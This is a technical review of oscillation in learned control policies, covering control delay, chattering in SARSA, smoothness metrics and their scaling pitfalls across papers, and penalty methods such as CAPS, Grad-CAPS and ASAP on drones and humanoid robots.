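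*Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) directly compares control rates in robots that learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than from rewards. The researchers trained three kinds of policy on movements recorded 60 times a second, and on the same movements reduced to 15 times a second. They then interpolated the slower output to 60 steps a second and measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. OpenVLA-OFT and PI0.5 had much higher jerk when trained on the 60 Hz movements, but Diffusion Policy did not.

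The size of the prediction errors probably explains the difference. At the team's speed limit of 120 millimetres per second, the robot can move 8 millimetres per step at 15 Hz, but only 2 at 60 Hz. When the policies drew a line on a whiteboard at 60 Hz, the average position error was 7.6 millimetres for OpenVLA-OFT, 1.2 for PI0.5 and 0.3 for Diffusion Policy. OpenVLA-OFT also rounds its actions to fixed levels, and the rounding errors become large compared with such short steps. If errors of this size vary from one step to the next, they can hide the intended movement.

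Slowing the controller down also has drawbacks. At 15 Hz the robots kept stopping and starting because they slowed down at each distant target. Diffusion Policy took about 41 seconds to draw the line at the low rate and 18 seconds at the high rate. A high control rate makes smooth motion possible but requires more accurate predictions.

### Acting on old information

To find the gain at which delay makes a loop unstable, suppose the controller applies the gain k to the error from one step earlier, like the robot that read its distance late. The error then follows

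e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1)

To find out whether errors grow or shrink, try a solution in which each step multiplies the error by a fixed number λ. This gives λ² − λ + k = 0, so

λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4k)) / 2

Above k = 1/4, the number under the square root is negative, so the two solutions are complex and the error swings around zero. The solutions have equal size and their product is k, so each has size √k. The swings shrink if k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. One step of delay therefore halves the gain at which the loop becomes unstable, from 2 to 1.

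| Gain k | No delay | One step of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | settles without swings | settles without swings |
| 0.8 | settles quickly without swings | swings shrink by 11% per step |
| 1 | solved in one step | endless swings |
| 1.2 | small swings that die out quickly | swings grow by about 10% per step |
| 1.8 | swings shrink by 20% per step | swings grow by 34% per step |

The same method gives a gain limit of about 0.62 for two steps of delay and 0.45 for three. A delay of 50 milliseconds is three steps for a controller that acts 60 times a second. An agent trained in a simulator without delay may therefore learn the ideal gain of 1 and then oscillate on hardware with slow sensors.

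The controller oscillates because it does not account for the correction it has already made. If it also stores its previous action, it can subtract that action from the old error to get the current error exactly. In this noiseless example, a gain of 1 then removes the error in one step again. Adding the previous action to the observation can thus prevent oscillation without the much lower gain that would otherwise be needed.

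### Chattering while the agent is still learning

During learning, the policy itself can flip back and forth, because a small change in the estimated values can change which action looks best. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) credits Geoffrey Gordon with first observing, in 1996, that the SARSA algorithm can oscillate this way forever. SARSA moves its estimate of an action's value towards the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the next action the agent took. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one.

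In Gordon's example, from the internal report *Chattering in SARSA(λ)*, the agent starts by choosing between two actions. Neither earns a reward, but one leads to a state where the agent receives −2 and the other to a state where it receives −1. Suppose the agent's value approximation is so coarse that it stores a single number for both of these states. That number approaches −2 if the agent mostly takes the worse route and −1 if it mostly takes the better one. Because both starting actions lead to a state with the same stored value, their estimates become almost equal, and a small random error determines which is higher. When the preferred route changes, the agent collects different rewards, and the shared number starts to move. *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) describes the same feedback in general terms, with slightly different estimates causing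 very different behaviour, which then produces different estimates.

*On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) reproduced the example with a softmax policy, which gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly differences in the estimates affect the probabilities. If one action's estimate is 0.02 above the other's, the agent chooses it 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.01, but 50.5% of the time at a temperature of 1. The estimates chattered at 0.01, where the policy is nearly deterministic. As Gordon had found, a decaying learning rate only slows the chattering.

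Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000), proved that these oscillations cannot grow without limit when the estimates are linear in the learned parameters. If the policy stayed fixed, the parameters would approach a point that depends on the policy, so when the policy changes, they start moving towards a different point. There are finitely many policies, so all these points fit inside a bounded region, and the parameters end up in a bounded region too. Gordon notes that the bound is too loose to show that the resulting estimates are useful.

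*Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* traces this explanation of chattering to a 1996 book by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis: each region of parameters has its own policy, and the boundaries between regions cause the chattering. In 1999 Richard Sutton listed how good these chattering solutions are as an open problem and suggested that they stayed near a good policy.

Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, show that learning can oscillate between policies even when the approximation can represent the optimal values exactly. They ran a simplified DQN three times on a problem with two states and two actions, starting each time close to the optimal policy. One run ended at the optimal policy, another at a worse one, and the third alternated between two policies, both worse than the optimal one.

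One explanation is that the updates on each side of a boundary between two policies can push the parameters towards it. For example, a parameter might move down when it is above zero and up when it is below. In what engineers call a sliding mode, the parameter settles at zero as the learning rate decreases, but the policy flips every time the parameter crosses zero.

It is less clear how much of this applies to large neural networks. Schaul and colleagues doubt that it explains the rapid policy changes they measured in Atari agents, because their networks should represent any policy's values fairly accurately. Gopalan and Thoppe's example does not resolve this doubt, because its approximation can represent the optimal values but not those of every policy. Competing agents can also cycle because each keeps adapting to the others, as happens in some markets.

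When a sliding mode occurs, it can also affect the finished policy. At a boundary, at least two actions have equal estimated values in some state. If training stops there, those actions stay nearly tied in the deployed policy, and a small change in what the agent observes may flip its action.

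## How is oscillation measured?

Three simple signals, each an action recorded 10 times a second, show how the common measures differ. The first alternates between +1 and −1 at every step. The second is a sine wave with an amplitude of 1 and a frequency of 0.5 hertz (Hz), or one cycle every two seconds. The third switches between +1 and −1 once an hour and stays constant in between.

### The smoothness score

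Research on learned policies mostly uses the smoothness score, Sm, which Mysore and colleagues introduced. Any recording is a sum of sine waves, and an algorithm called the fast Fourier transform finds the size of each one. If there are n waves with frequencies f_i and amplitudes M_i, and the sampling rate is fs, then

Sm = (2 / (n·fs)) · Σ M_i·f_i

A recording cannot show frequencies above half its sampling rate, because each cycle needs at least two samples. Dividing each frequency f_i by fs/2 therefore gives a fraction between 0 and 1. Sm multiplies this fraction by the wave's amplitude M_i and averages the result over all the waves. A lower score means a smoother signal. Because the formula divides by the number of waves rather than their total amplitude, doubling every action doubles the score.

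Sampling for ten seconds at 10 samples a second gives 100 samples and 50 frequencies, from 0.1 to 5 Hz. The alternating signal is a single wave of amplitude 1 at 5 Hz, so its score is 2/(50·10) × 5 = 0.02. The sine wave, at 0.5 Hz, scores 2/(50·10) × 0.5 = 0.002, a tenth as much.

Earlier researchers looked for tall peaks at high frequencies. Mysore and colleagues found that signals from neural networks often have no clear peak, because their variation is spread across many frequencies. A sum over all frequencies includes this variation.

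Another option is the share of the signal's power above a cut-off frequency. Power is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so a small fast movement can add little to the share when there is also a large slow one. If the 0.5 Hz sine wave also carries a 4 Hz vibration of amplitude 0.1, only 1% of its power is above 1 Hz, but Sm rises from 0.002 to 0.0036. The share also doesn't depend on the overall size of the signal. An action that is constant apart from a 4 Hz vibration of amplitude 0.001 has all its variation above 1 Hz, even if the vibration is too small to matter.

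### Step changes, second differences and jerk

The mean absolute step change is the average size of a(t+1) − a(t), where a(t) is the action at step t. It is 2 for the alternating signal and 0.2 for the sine wave. In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for an 80 kg humanoid robot and averaged the squared step change, which they call the action rate. Squaring gives large jumps more weight, so the alternating signal scores 82 times as high as the sine wave instead of 10 times.

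Neither version distinguishes steady movement from zigzags. The sequences 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 both change by 0.2 at every step. The second difference, a(t+1) − 2a(t) + a(t−1), separates them because it measures how much the change differs from one step to the next. It is zero for the steady rise and 0.4 in size for the zigzag. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) penalises this kind of change to reduce zigzags.

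*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) uses a version that divides the second difference by roughly the net distance the action moves over the two steps. For small actions, this makes the result independent of the units. A perfect zigzag returns to its starting value after two steps, so the divisor is almost zero and even a tiny zigzag gets a very high value.

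Passengers and gears are sensitive to jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If the action is a target position that the machine follows closely, jerk is the third difference of the action divided by the cube of the time step. If the action is a force on a fixed mass, jerk is proportional to the first difference of the action divided by the time step. Calculating jerk from measured positions amplifies measurement errors. A single error of 1 millimetre can change the result by 3 metres per second cubed at 10 samples a second, and by 3,000 at 100 samples a second.

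### A jump once an hour

| Measure | Alternating every step | 0.5 Hz sine wave | Jump once an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sm, averaged over ten-second recordings | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.00004 |
| Mean absolute step change | 2 | 0.2 | 0.00006 |
| Mean absolute second difference | 4 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| Share of power above 1 Hz | 100% | 0% | 0.005% |
| Variance | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Of the 360 ten-second recordings in an hour of the hourly signal, 359 contain no jump and score zero. The remaining one scores about 0.015 if the jump falls in its middle. The average score is about a fiftieth of the sine wave's. By this measure the hourly signal is very smooth, although it is pure bang-bang control and each jump might start a power station or double a tariff.

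The result depends on cutting the recording into short pieces. A sharp jump contains waves of all frequencies, with amplitudes roughly inversely proportional to frequency, so M_i·f_i is about as large for the fastest waves as for the slowest. In a single recording lasting many hours, the sum of M_i·f_i is 5 for the alternating signal, 3.7 for the hourly signal and 0.5 for the sine wave. The hourly signal's sum is now seven times the sine wave's. Evenly spaced jumps every half hour or every five hours would give almost the same sum as hourly jumps, so Sm is a poor measure of how often a signal jumps.

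### Counting switches

For an agent that picks from a list of actions, the size of a change often has no meaning. If the numbers are only labels, moving from action 2 to action 7 is not a bigger change than moving from 2 to 3. Researchers therefore usually count how many times the agent switches actions in a given time. Tsai and colleagues, for example, recorded 26.8 switches per ten-second flight for their quadcopter.

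The number of available actions affects how often an agent switches between them. An agent that chooses at random switches on half of its steps with two actions and on 95% with twenty. A plain count of switches also treats them all alike. A car that changes lane to take an exit and a car that changes lane and immediately returns differ by only one switch, so it helps to count quick returns to the previous action separately.

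### Disturbing the input

All these measures describe the actions an agent happened to take. To test the policy itself, researchers can alter its observations slightly and see how much its output changes. Ahn and colleagues added ten random disturbances to each observation that a policy encountered, calculated the squared change in the action, and halved the average. They scaled the disturbances to the usual spread of each sensor reading, since an error of 0.1 may be large for an angle and negligible for a speed.

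The earlier controller a = e + 50z acts like a = e while z stays at zero, but this test can tell them apart. With random errors of up to 0.02 in both readings, the test gives about 0.17 for a = e + 50z and 0.00007 for a = e.

The result means little without the size of the disturbance. If a policy responds roughly in proportion to small disturbances, doubling them quadruples the squared change. For one set of hopping-robot policies, Ahn and colleagues' measure rose from 0.00013 to 0.0045 when they made the disturbances six times as large. This 35-fold increase is close to the 36-fold increase that proportional responses would give.

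Random disturbances can also miss the worst case. Suppose a policy has 100 inputs and reacts strongly only to input changes in one direction, which may involve many inputs at once. A disturbance in a random direction then typically moves the action about a tenth as far as an equally large disturbance in the worst direction.

### Price volatility

Economists usually describe variable prices by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, argue that variance is a poor guide to the fast changes that threaten an electricity system. They use incremental mean volatility (IMV), which for a price p(t) is the long-run average of

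|ρ(p(t+1)) − ρ(p(t))|

The function ρ sets the scale. The team is mainly interested in the logarithm, which makes a rise from 10 to 20 count the same as a rise from 100 to 200. Without scaling, IMV is the mean absolute step change.

Suppose a price is 10 for half the day and 20 for the other half. If it switches every hour, its log-scaled IMV is 0.69 per hour. If it stays at 10 for twelve hours and then at 20 for twelve, the IMV is 0.058 per hour. Both patterns have a variance of 25, because variance does not depend on the order of the prices.

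IMV, in turn, can be low even when a price slowly moves a long way. A price that rises by 1% every hour almost triples in 100 hours, from 10 to about 27, and a household paying it would not call it stable. Another price alternates between 10 and 10.1. Both have an IMV of about 0.01, but their standard deviations (the square root of the variance) are about 4.9 and 0.05.

The logarithm also causes a problem in electricity markets, where wholesale prices can be negative and so have no logarithm. IMV is zero for any signal that settles down, however much it moved beforehand. Roozbehani and colleagues therefore also define an aggregate version that adds up the changes without averaging them. Without scaling, this version is the total movement calculated earlier for the one-line controller's actions.

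None of these measures distinguishes a slow rise and quick fall in price from the reverse. If a fuel price falls by 1 cent a day for five days and then rises by 5 cents the next day, its average absolute change is 1.67 cents a day, and the same series in reverse gives the same figure. The difference matters because slow falls followed by a quick rise resemble an Edgeworth cycle, in which rivals undercut each other until one raises its price. Researchers often look for such cycles by checking whether the median daily change is negative.

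Holt, Igami and Scheidegger (2022), in *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles*, compared ten detection methods on fuel prices from two Australian states and Germany. They judged the methods against labels that research assistants had assigned by eye to three-month price records. Most methods did well in Australia, but several detected no cycles in Germany, although the assistants had unanimously labelled up to 40% of the German records as cycling. By the assistants' labels, German stations earned lower margins when their prices cycled. Six of the ten methods either missed the cycles or led to the opposite conclusion, that margins were higher, so the choice of measure can reverse a finding that matters for competition policy.

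### Why scores from different papers are not comparable

Mysore and colleagues reported an Sm of 0.00932 for SAC on Pendulum, a standard task in which a motor swings a pole upright and balances it. In 2026, Ahn and colleagues reported an Sm of 0.984 for the same algorithm and task, 106 times as much. The returns were similar, at −140 and −149.

Most of the gap probably comes from how software scales the Fourier transform. For a recording of N samples, the transform gives a sine wave of amplitude 1 a magnitude of N/2. Some programs divide by N/2 to recover the amplitude, while others use the raw magnitude. A Pendulum episode has 200 steps, so the raw score is 100 times as high. On the raw scale the original score would be 0.932, which leaves a difference of only 6%.

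The task's limits support this explanation. SAC keeps the torque between −2 and 2, so the mean squared torque is at most 4 and the squared amplitudes add up to at most 8. With 100 frequencies, the highest possible Sm is √(8/(3·100)), or about 0.16, so a score of 0.984 is impossible if M_i is the true amplitude. The original score of 0.009 is too low for the raw scale. On that scale, a single jump from no torque to full torque halfway through an episode scores about 0.74, so 0.009 would mean that the torque hardly changed at all.

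The scores on other tasks show the same pattern. If the papers differ in scaling, the gap should be larger on tasks with longer episodes. The table compares the original SAC scores with those of Kwak and Hwang:

| Task | Steps per episode | Original score | 2026 score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 50 | 0.0060 | 0.051 | 8.5 |
| Pendulum | 200 | 0.0093 | 0.421 | 45 |
| Ant | up to 1,000 | 0.0065 | 1.715 | 263 |

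With PPO, the ratios are 7.6, 41 and 246. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (Christmann, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also reported PPO scores 83 times as high as the original paper's on Pendulum and 319 times as high on Ant.

Scaling does not explain all the differences between reported values. Kwak and Hwang, who also co-wrote the paper by Ahn and colleagues, reported 0.421 for SAC on Pendulum, less than half the 0.984 in that paper. The returns were again almost equal, at −146 and −149. Ahn and colleagues used a published collection of tuned training settings, which may account for some of the difference. The match to within 6% is therefore partly luck, but this factor of about two is much smaller than the factor of 100 from scaling.

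Even when papers use the same scaling, their scores can differ because their recordings differ in length. With true amplitudes, the sine wave's score halves when the recording is twice as long. With raw numbers, it stays at 0.1, but the score of random jitter doubles when the recording is four times as long. This may have affected Ahn and colleagues' noise tests on the hopping robot. When they increased the noise from 0.3 to 0.5 of each reading's normal spread, the SAC policy's score dropped from 2.59 to 2.50, while its return kept declining. An episode ends when the robot falls, so the noisier episodes were probably shorter, which lowers a raw score.

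The control rate also affects Sm. On the raw scale, the 0.5 Hz sine wave scores 0.1 at 10 samples a second and 0.02 at 50, although the machine makes the same movement. Christmann and colleagues write that Sm does not depend on the control rate, which is true on this scale of an action that reverses at every step. Expressing a valve position in percent instead of as a fraction multiplies its score by 100. Mysore and colleagues warned from the start that comparing scores across tasks may not be meaningful. Comparisons are safest within a single paper, on one task and with one program.

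### Many agents at once

Measuring oscillation in each device separately cannot show whether many devices switch at the same time. Suppose 1,000 homes each have a 2-kilowatt heater that runs for one hour a day. Each heater switches twice a day, so any measure of a single heater's oscillation gives a low value. If all the heaters start at midnight, demand jumps by 2,000 kilowatts. If their starting times are spread evenly over the day, about 42 heaters run at any moment and demand stays near 83 kilowatts.

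Only some measures of total demand can distinguish heaters that start together from heaters whose starts are spread out. In both cases the total moves by 4,000 kilowatts a day, in two large jumps if the heaters start together and in 2,000 small ones if they don't. The mean absolute step change is therefore the same, provided the recording is fine enough to separate the small jumps. The largest jump and the standard deviation are both much larger when the heaters start together. The standard deviation is then about 400 kilowatts, compared with about 1 when the starts are spread out.

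Rapid switching can also cancel out. If half the heaters turn on whenever the other half turn off, every heater chatters while the total stays constant. Holt and colleagues note that a market may similarly have a cycle that is hard to see in either firm's prices if prices can change only in large steps and two firms take turns to move.

### Why a smooth action does not show a stable loop

Roozbehani and colleagues use the standard two-part definition of stability. A system that starts close enough to its resting point must stay within any chosen distance of it, and must eventually return to it. The one-line controller with a gain of 2 meets only the first condition, because its error keeps alternating without growing or shrinking.

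Measuring oscillation by changes in the action can make an unstable loop look more stable than a stable one. With an initial error of 1 and a gain of 1.8, the error dies out, but the action changes by an average of 0.8 per step over the first 20 steps. With a gain of −0.1, the error grows to almost seven times its initial size over the same period, but the action changes by an average of only 0.03 per step.

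A more direct test is to disturb the system, record its state and see how quickly the disturbance fades. Data from normal operation may not reveal instability, because in a simulator without noise, an unstable loop that starts exactly at its resting point stays there.

### What to report about a deployed agent

A useful report has to give the control rate, the sampling rate and the recording length. If a log keeps only every tenth value of the alternating signal, it contains only +1 and shows no oscillation. The report should also state where in the system the action was recorded, because engineers often smooth a policy's output with a filter before it reaches the motor. Christmann and colleagues note that this filtering can increase the oscillation in the unfiltered output.

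The effects of oscillation are easier to judge in physical units. In flight tests by Mysore and colleagues, their smoother drone controllers drew an average of 4.86 amps, compared with 22.87 amps for Neuroflight. The current fell by 79%, while the smoothness score improved by 96%. The current is more useful than the smoothness score for judging overheating or battery life.

Researchers should also report the amount of sensor noise, because a score from a noiseless simulator is weak evidence of performance with real sensors. If the deployed agent still samples its actions from a distribution, they should score the sampled actions rather than the mean action.

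An average can hide short bursts of oscillation. If an action alternates between +1 and −1 for one minute a day and is otherwise constant, its mean step change is 0.0014, far below the sine wave's 0.2, even though it reverses about 600 times in that minute. Christmann and colleagues saw such bursts when they lifted their walking robot off the ground or turned it over, and warned that they could damage the hardware. A report should therefore also give the mean step change for the worst minute or hour and the conditions that caused it.

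Averages over several training runs can be just as misleading, because an operator deploys only one of the resulting policies. On two of the four standard simulated tasks that Christmann and colleagues tested, the standard deviation of ordinary PPO's smoothness score across nine runs was larger than the mean.

Finally, the smoothness score must be reported with the return or success rate, because an agent can be smooth by doing very little. When Christmann and colleagues tested smoothing methods on a task where a simulated hand turns a cube, one method cut the score from 1.82 to 0.09 (lower is smoother), but the return fell from 5,025 to 166.

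## What happens when changes in action are penalised?

The most direct remedy for chatter is to penalise changes in action during training. Designers can put the penalty in the reward, so that the agent receives less reward whenever its action changes, or in the loss, the quantity that the training algorithm lowers each time it updates the policy.

### A penalty in the reward and a penalty in the loss

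A reward penalty of weight w changes the agent's reward at each step from r to r − w·|a(t) − a(t−1)|. The critic learns to predict future rewards and penalties together, and the policy learns about both only through these predictions. Mysore and colleagues object that the policy gets this information indirectly, that tuning such rewards is tedious, and that the trained policy is not guaranteed to behave smoothly.

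A loss penalty discourages changes in action without altering the rewards. The algorithm takes two consecutive states from its records, computes the policy's action in each, and adds the distance between the actions to the loss. It can calculate exactly how each network parameter affects this distance, so it doesn't need a critic to estimate the effect.

However, the loss penalty treats the recorded states as fixed, although a different action would have led to a different next state. Suppose the tilt error e of a balanced pole grows by half at every step without correction. With the action k·e, the next error is (1.5 − k)e, so the error shrinks only if k is between 0.5 and 2.5. For two recorded errors e and e′, the actions differ by k·|e − e′|, so lowering k always lowers the loss penalty, even when k is below 0.5 and the pole is falling.

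A reward penalty includes the effect of an action on later changes in action. Over 100 steps from an error of 1, the squared changes in action add up to 0.008 at k = 0.55 and to about 85 at k = 0.45, because at the lower gain the error and the action keep growing. The penalty therefore strongly discourages the agent from letting k fall below 0.5. With a loss penalty, only the task part of the loss discourages this, and the penalty can override it if its weight is large enough.

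Reward penalties also penalise exploration, because they apply to the actions the agent actually takes, including the random part. If this part is independent from step to step and has variance v, it adds 2v to the average squared change in action. Loss penalties usually apply to the policy's mean action, so the randomness doesn't increase them.

### Reward penalties when rewards are rare

Chen and colleagues tested a reward penalty of 0.05 for every switch of action in two simulated driving tasks. They trained DQN, SAC and a method of their own with the penalty and evaluated them without it. In the overtaking task, all three switched less often. In the intersection task, where rewards are sparse, the penalty backfired. The team suspects it distorted the original reward so much that the agents got stuck in a poor local optimum.

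It is odd that a penalty for switching could increase switching, since even an agent that has learned nothing else can avoid the penalty by never changing its action. One possible explanation is that Chen and colleagues measure switching as the share of steps on which the action changes. A car that crosses in 20 steps with four switches scores 0.2 and receives a total penalty of 0.2. A car that crashes after five steps with two switches scores 0.4 but receives a penalty of only 0.1. If the agent rarely finds the reward for crossing, the smaller penalty may lead it to end episodes early.

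Ahn and colleagues say that reward penalties are known to increase oscillation when rewards are sparse. The driving experiment only weakly supports such a general claim, because the two tasks differ in more than how often they give rewards. There is better evidence that penalties can make agents stop acting, as the Gaussian agents of Seyde and colleagues did when large actions were penalised and rewards were sparse.

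### How CAPS works

Mysore and colleagues introduced the best-known loss penalty, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS). If J is the objective that the ordinary algorithm maximises, CAPS maximises

J − λ_T·L_T − λ_S·L_S

The temporal term L_T is the distance between the policy's actions in a recorded state and in the next state. The spatial term L_S is the distance between its actions in the recorded state and in a copy of that state with normally distributed noise added. The standard deviation of this noise matches that of the expected sensor noise. The weights λ_T and λ_S determine how strongly each term counts against the return.

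The earlier controller a = e + 50z shows why CAPS has two terms. If e falls from 1 to 0.9 during a step and z stays at zero, the temporal term is 0.1, the same as for a = e. The spatial term varies both readings. With a standard deviation of 0.02 in each, it averages about 0.8 for a = e + 50z and 0.016 for a = e. The spatial term therefore penalises the large coefficient of z even if z never moves in the simulator.

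The spatial penalty also depends on the width of the random disturbance. If the standard deviation is 0.01, a controller that jumps from −1 to +1 at zero error incurs almost no spatial penalty at an error of 0.1, because nearly all the neighbours lie on the same side of the jump. Mysore and colleagues set the penalties separately for each algorithm and task, so CAPS still needs tuning, as reward penalties do.

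### What CAPS achieved in simulation

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS with four algorithms on four simulated tasks, training 11 agents for each combination. The average smoothness score fell in all 16 combinations. The table shows the two tasks where the effect on return differed most: swinging up a pendulum and making a four-legged "ant" walk. DDPG is an older algorithm related to TD3. Smoothness scores are in thousandths on the original paper's scale.

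| Algorithm | Pendulum: score | Pendulum: return | Ant: score | Ant: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 47.6 → 7.1 | −146 → −188 | 2.7 → 1.3 | 225 → 253 |
| TD3 | 43.9 → 5.9 | −153 → −173 | 9.1 → 7.9 | 3,088 → 3,872 |
| SAC | 9.3 → 4.9 | −140 → −166 | 6.5 → 6.1 | 3,366 → 4,209 |
| PPO | 9.3 → 8.1 | −669 → −590 | 6.1 → 1.6 | 3,735 → 4,257 |

On Pendulum, DDPG's score fell by 85%, but its return also worsened, and TD3 and SAC showed the same trade-off. Mysore and colleagues attribute the worse returns to smoother agents taking longer to reach the goal. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) notes that the optimal swing-up policy is non-smooth, so some loss is to be expected, although the smoothed policies in that paper lost only 4 points of return. PPO's apparent improvement is weak evidence of a real gain, because its returns varied by hundreds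 of points between runs.

Average returns on the ant task rose for all four algorithms. Each gain is less than two standard errors, so none is convincing on its own. SAC's smoothness on this task changed little relative to the variation between runs.

### The drone test

The team then trained PPO controllers in simulation to make a quadrotor drone follow a pilot's commanded rotation rates, and flew them on the real machine. They compared these controllers with Neuroflight and with a PID controller, a standard design that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The results for real flight were:

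| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| PPO, temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| PPO, spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| PPO, both terms (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS used almost 80% less power than Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller, but its tracking error was nearly 80% higher. The classical PID controller achieved about 82% of CAPS's reduction in current and tracked slightly better than Neuroflight. CAPS therefore fixed a problem in Neuroflight that the PID controller did not have.

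The penalty may not account for all of the saving, because the rewards also differed. Neuroflight's reward had many carefully tuned parts, while the CAPS agents were trained on a simpler one based on tracking error and a minimum thrust. Mysore and colleagues did not fly agents trained on the simpler reward without the penalty, which they thought unlikely to be safe. The gain in reliability was clearer, as all the CAPS agents were fit to fly, whereas most Neuroflight agents had failed on the real drone. The CAPS agents also needed about a tenth as much training data.

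The team expected the spatial term to help controllers cope with the move to real hardware. But with the spatial term alone, the smoothness score still rose 18-fold from simulation to flight, barely less than the 20-fold rise with the temporal term alone. With both terms, it rose 8-fold. The spatial term alone gave smoother flight than the temporal term alone mainly because its policies were already smoother in simulation. However, those policies tracked the pilot's commands poorly.

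Smoothing the output with a filter after training would be simpler, but it can interfere with a policy trained without the filter. On their one-dimensional tracking task, Mysore and colleagues found that two common filters caused overshoot and small oscillations, and a third made the controller lose control completely. A filter delays the response, much like a slow sensor. The one-line example with k = 1 settles in one step, but if each action is averaged with the previous one, it oscillates, and the swings shrink by only 29% per step.

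### Grad-CAPS allows steady movement

CAPS penalises every change in action, including the steady turn of a steering wheel at the start of a bend. To avoid this, *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* proposed Grad-CAPS, which drops the spatial term and penalises the second difference of the actions, which is zero when the action changes at a constant rate.

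The policy could still reduce this penalty by making all its movements smaller, since halving every action also halves every second difference. The paper therefore divides the second difference by the action's net movement over the two steps:

| Two consecutive changes | Second difference | Divided by net movement |
|---|---|---|
| +15, −10 | 25 | 5 |
| +3, −2 | 5 | 5 |
| +10, +15 | 5 | 0.2 |
| +2, +3 | 1 | 0.2 |

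After the division, the penalty for the zigzags is 25 times the penalty for the steady movements at either scale. The final version instead multiplies the second difference by tanh(1/d), where d is the size of the net movement, to keep the penalty for a perfect zigzag from becoming enormous.

This safeguard removes most of the intended effect. For a single action between −1 and 1, d is at most 2, so the factor is always between 0.46 and 1 and the penalty is close to the plain second difference. Kwak and Hwang divide by tanh(d), which preserves the scaling for small movements, and Jiang and colleagues leave out the division. Results reported for "Grad-CAPS" therefore come from three different formulas.

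In a test with SAC, agents had to predict the next point of a moving target. When the target followed a cosine wave, the average change in action was 0.29 without a penalty, 0.17 with Grad-CAPS and 0.09 with CAPS. The returns were −16.6, −14.2 and −20.7, so the CAPS agent had the smoothest actions but followed the target worst. On a square wave, which jumps between two levels, CAPS again did worst, with a return of −18.6 compared with −14.3 for each of the others.

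The formula does not explain the square-wave result. A single jump of 1 adds 1 to the total CAPS penalty but 2 to the total second difference, 1 when the action starts to move and 1 when it stops. Grad-CAPS favours steady movement over sudden jumps, so its advantage here may come from the weights the researchers chose.

### Comparing the two placements on a humanoid robot

Jiang and colleagues trained a humanoid to imitate recorded human movements and compared penalties in the reward with penalties in the loss. They counted a clip as a success if the simulated robot stayed within fixed error limits throughout. The table gives results on movements the policies had not trained on. The last column is the share of the action's power between 8 and 25 Hz, the range where the team looked for jitter.

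| Smoothness penalty | Success, ordinary clips | Success, hard clips | Action rate | Power at 8–25 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward | 98.2% | 91.8% | 0.54 | 0.9% |
| None | 99.5% | 95.3% | 1.46 | 6.3% |
| CAPS temporal term in the loss | 98.8% | 93.3% | 0.85 | 1.1% |
| Grad-CAPS in the loss | 99.0% | 93.4% | 0.56 | 0.7% |

Removing the reward penalty cut failures on the hard clips from 8.2% to 4.7%, but the action rate almost tripled. Jitter increased on 4,309 of the 4,319 clips, not just the hard ones. Grad-CAPS brought the action rate back almost to its original level and kept a little under half of the improvement on hard clips.

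This is good evidence that the loss penalty gave a better compromise for this robot, but it doesn't isolate the effect of putting the penalty in the loss rather than the reward. The reward version also penalised torque, joint speed and joint acceleration. The loss versions did not, which may explain part of their better tracking. A smaller reward penalty might also have given a similar compromise.

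Some clips still showed a slow sway, even when the team increased the loss penalties. Both penalties depend only on differences between neighbouring time steps, which are small for a slow swing. At 50 actions a second, a sway of amplitude 1 at 0.5 Hz changes the action by at most 0.06 per step, with a second difference of at most 0.004. A vibration at 12.5 Hz with a tenth of the amplitude changes it by up to 0.14 per step, with a second difference of up to 0.2. A policy can therefore stop chattering and still sustain a large, slow limit cycle.

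### ASAP replaces the artificial neighbours

In January 2026, Kwak and Hwang revisited the spatial term, objecting that artificial neighbours do not reflect how the system behaves. For example, adding random numbers to a robot's joint angles and speeds may produce a state that the robot never reaches, and smoothing the policy there can restrict the policy for no benefit.

The method Action Smoothing by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States (ASAP) treats two states as similar if both can follow the same preceding state. If noise can shift the next state by at most a distance d from where it would be without noise, two such states are at most 2d apart.

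ASAP adds a second output to the policy network that predicts the policy's next action from the preceding state. One loss moves this prediction towards the policy's actual action, and another moves the action towards the prediction. Each loss holds its target fixed, so the designer can weight the two separately. Kwak and Hwang also include their version of the Grad-CAPS penalty.

Suppose a state leads to an error e of 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, and the policy is a = 2e. The policy chooses 1.8 or 2.2, and the best prediction of the action is their average, 2. Pulling both actions towards 2 makes the policy less sensitive to the difference between the two errors.

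This depends on the same state sometimes leading to different next states. In a simulator without noise, each state leads to only one next state if the policy never acts randomly, so a perfect prediction would equal the action and the spatial term would vanish. Random exploration and imperfect predictions keep the term from vanishing during training.

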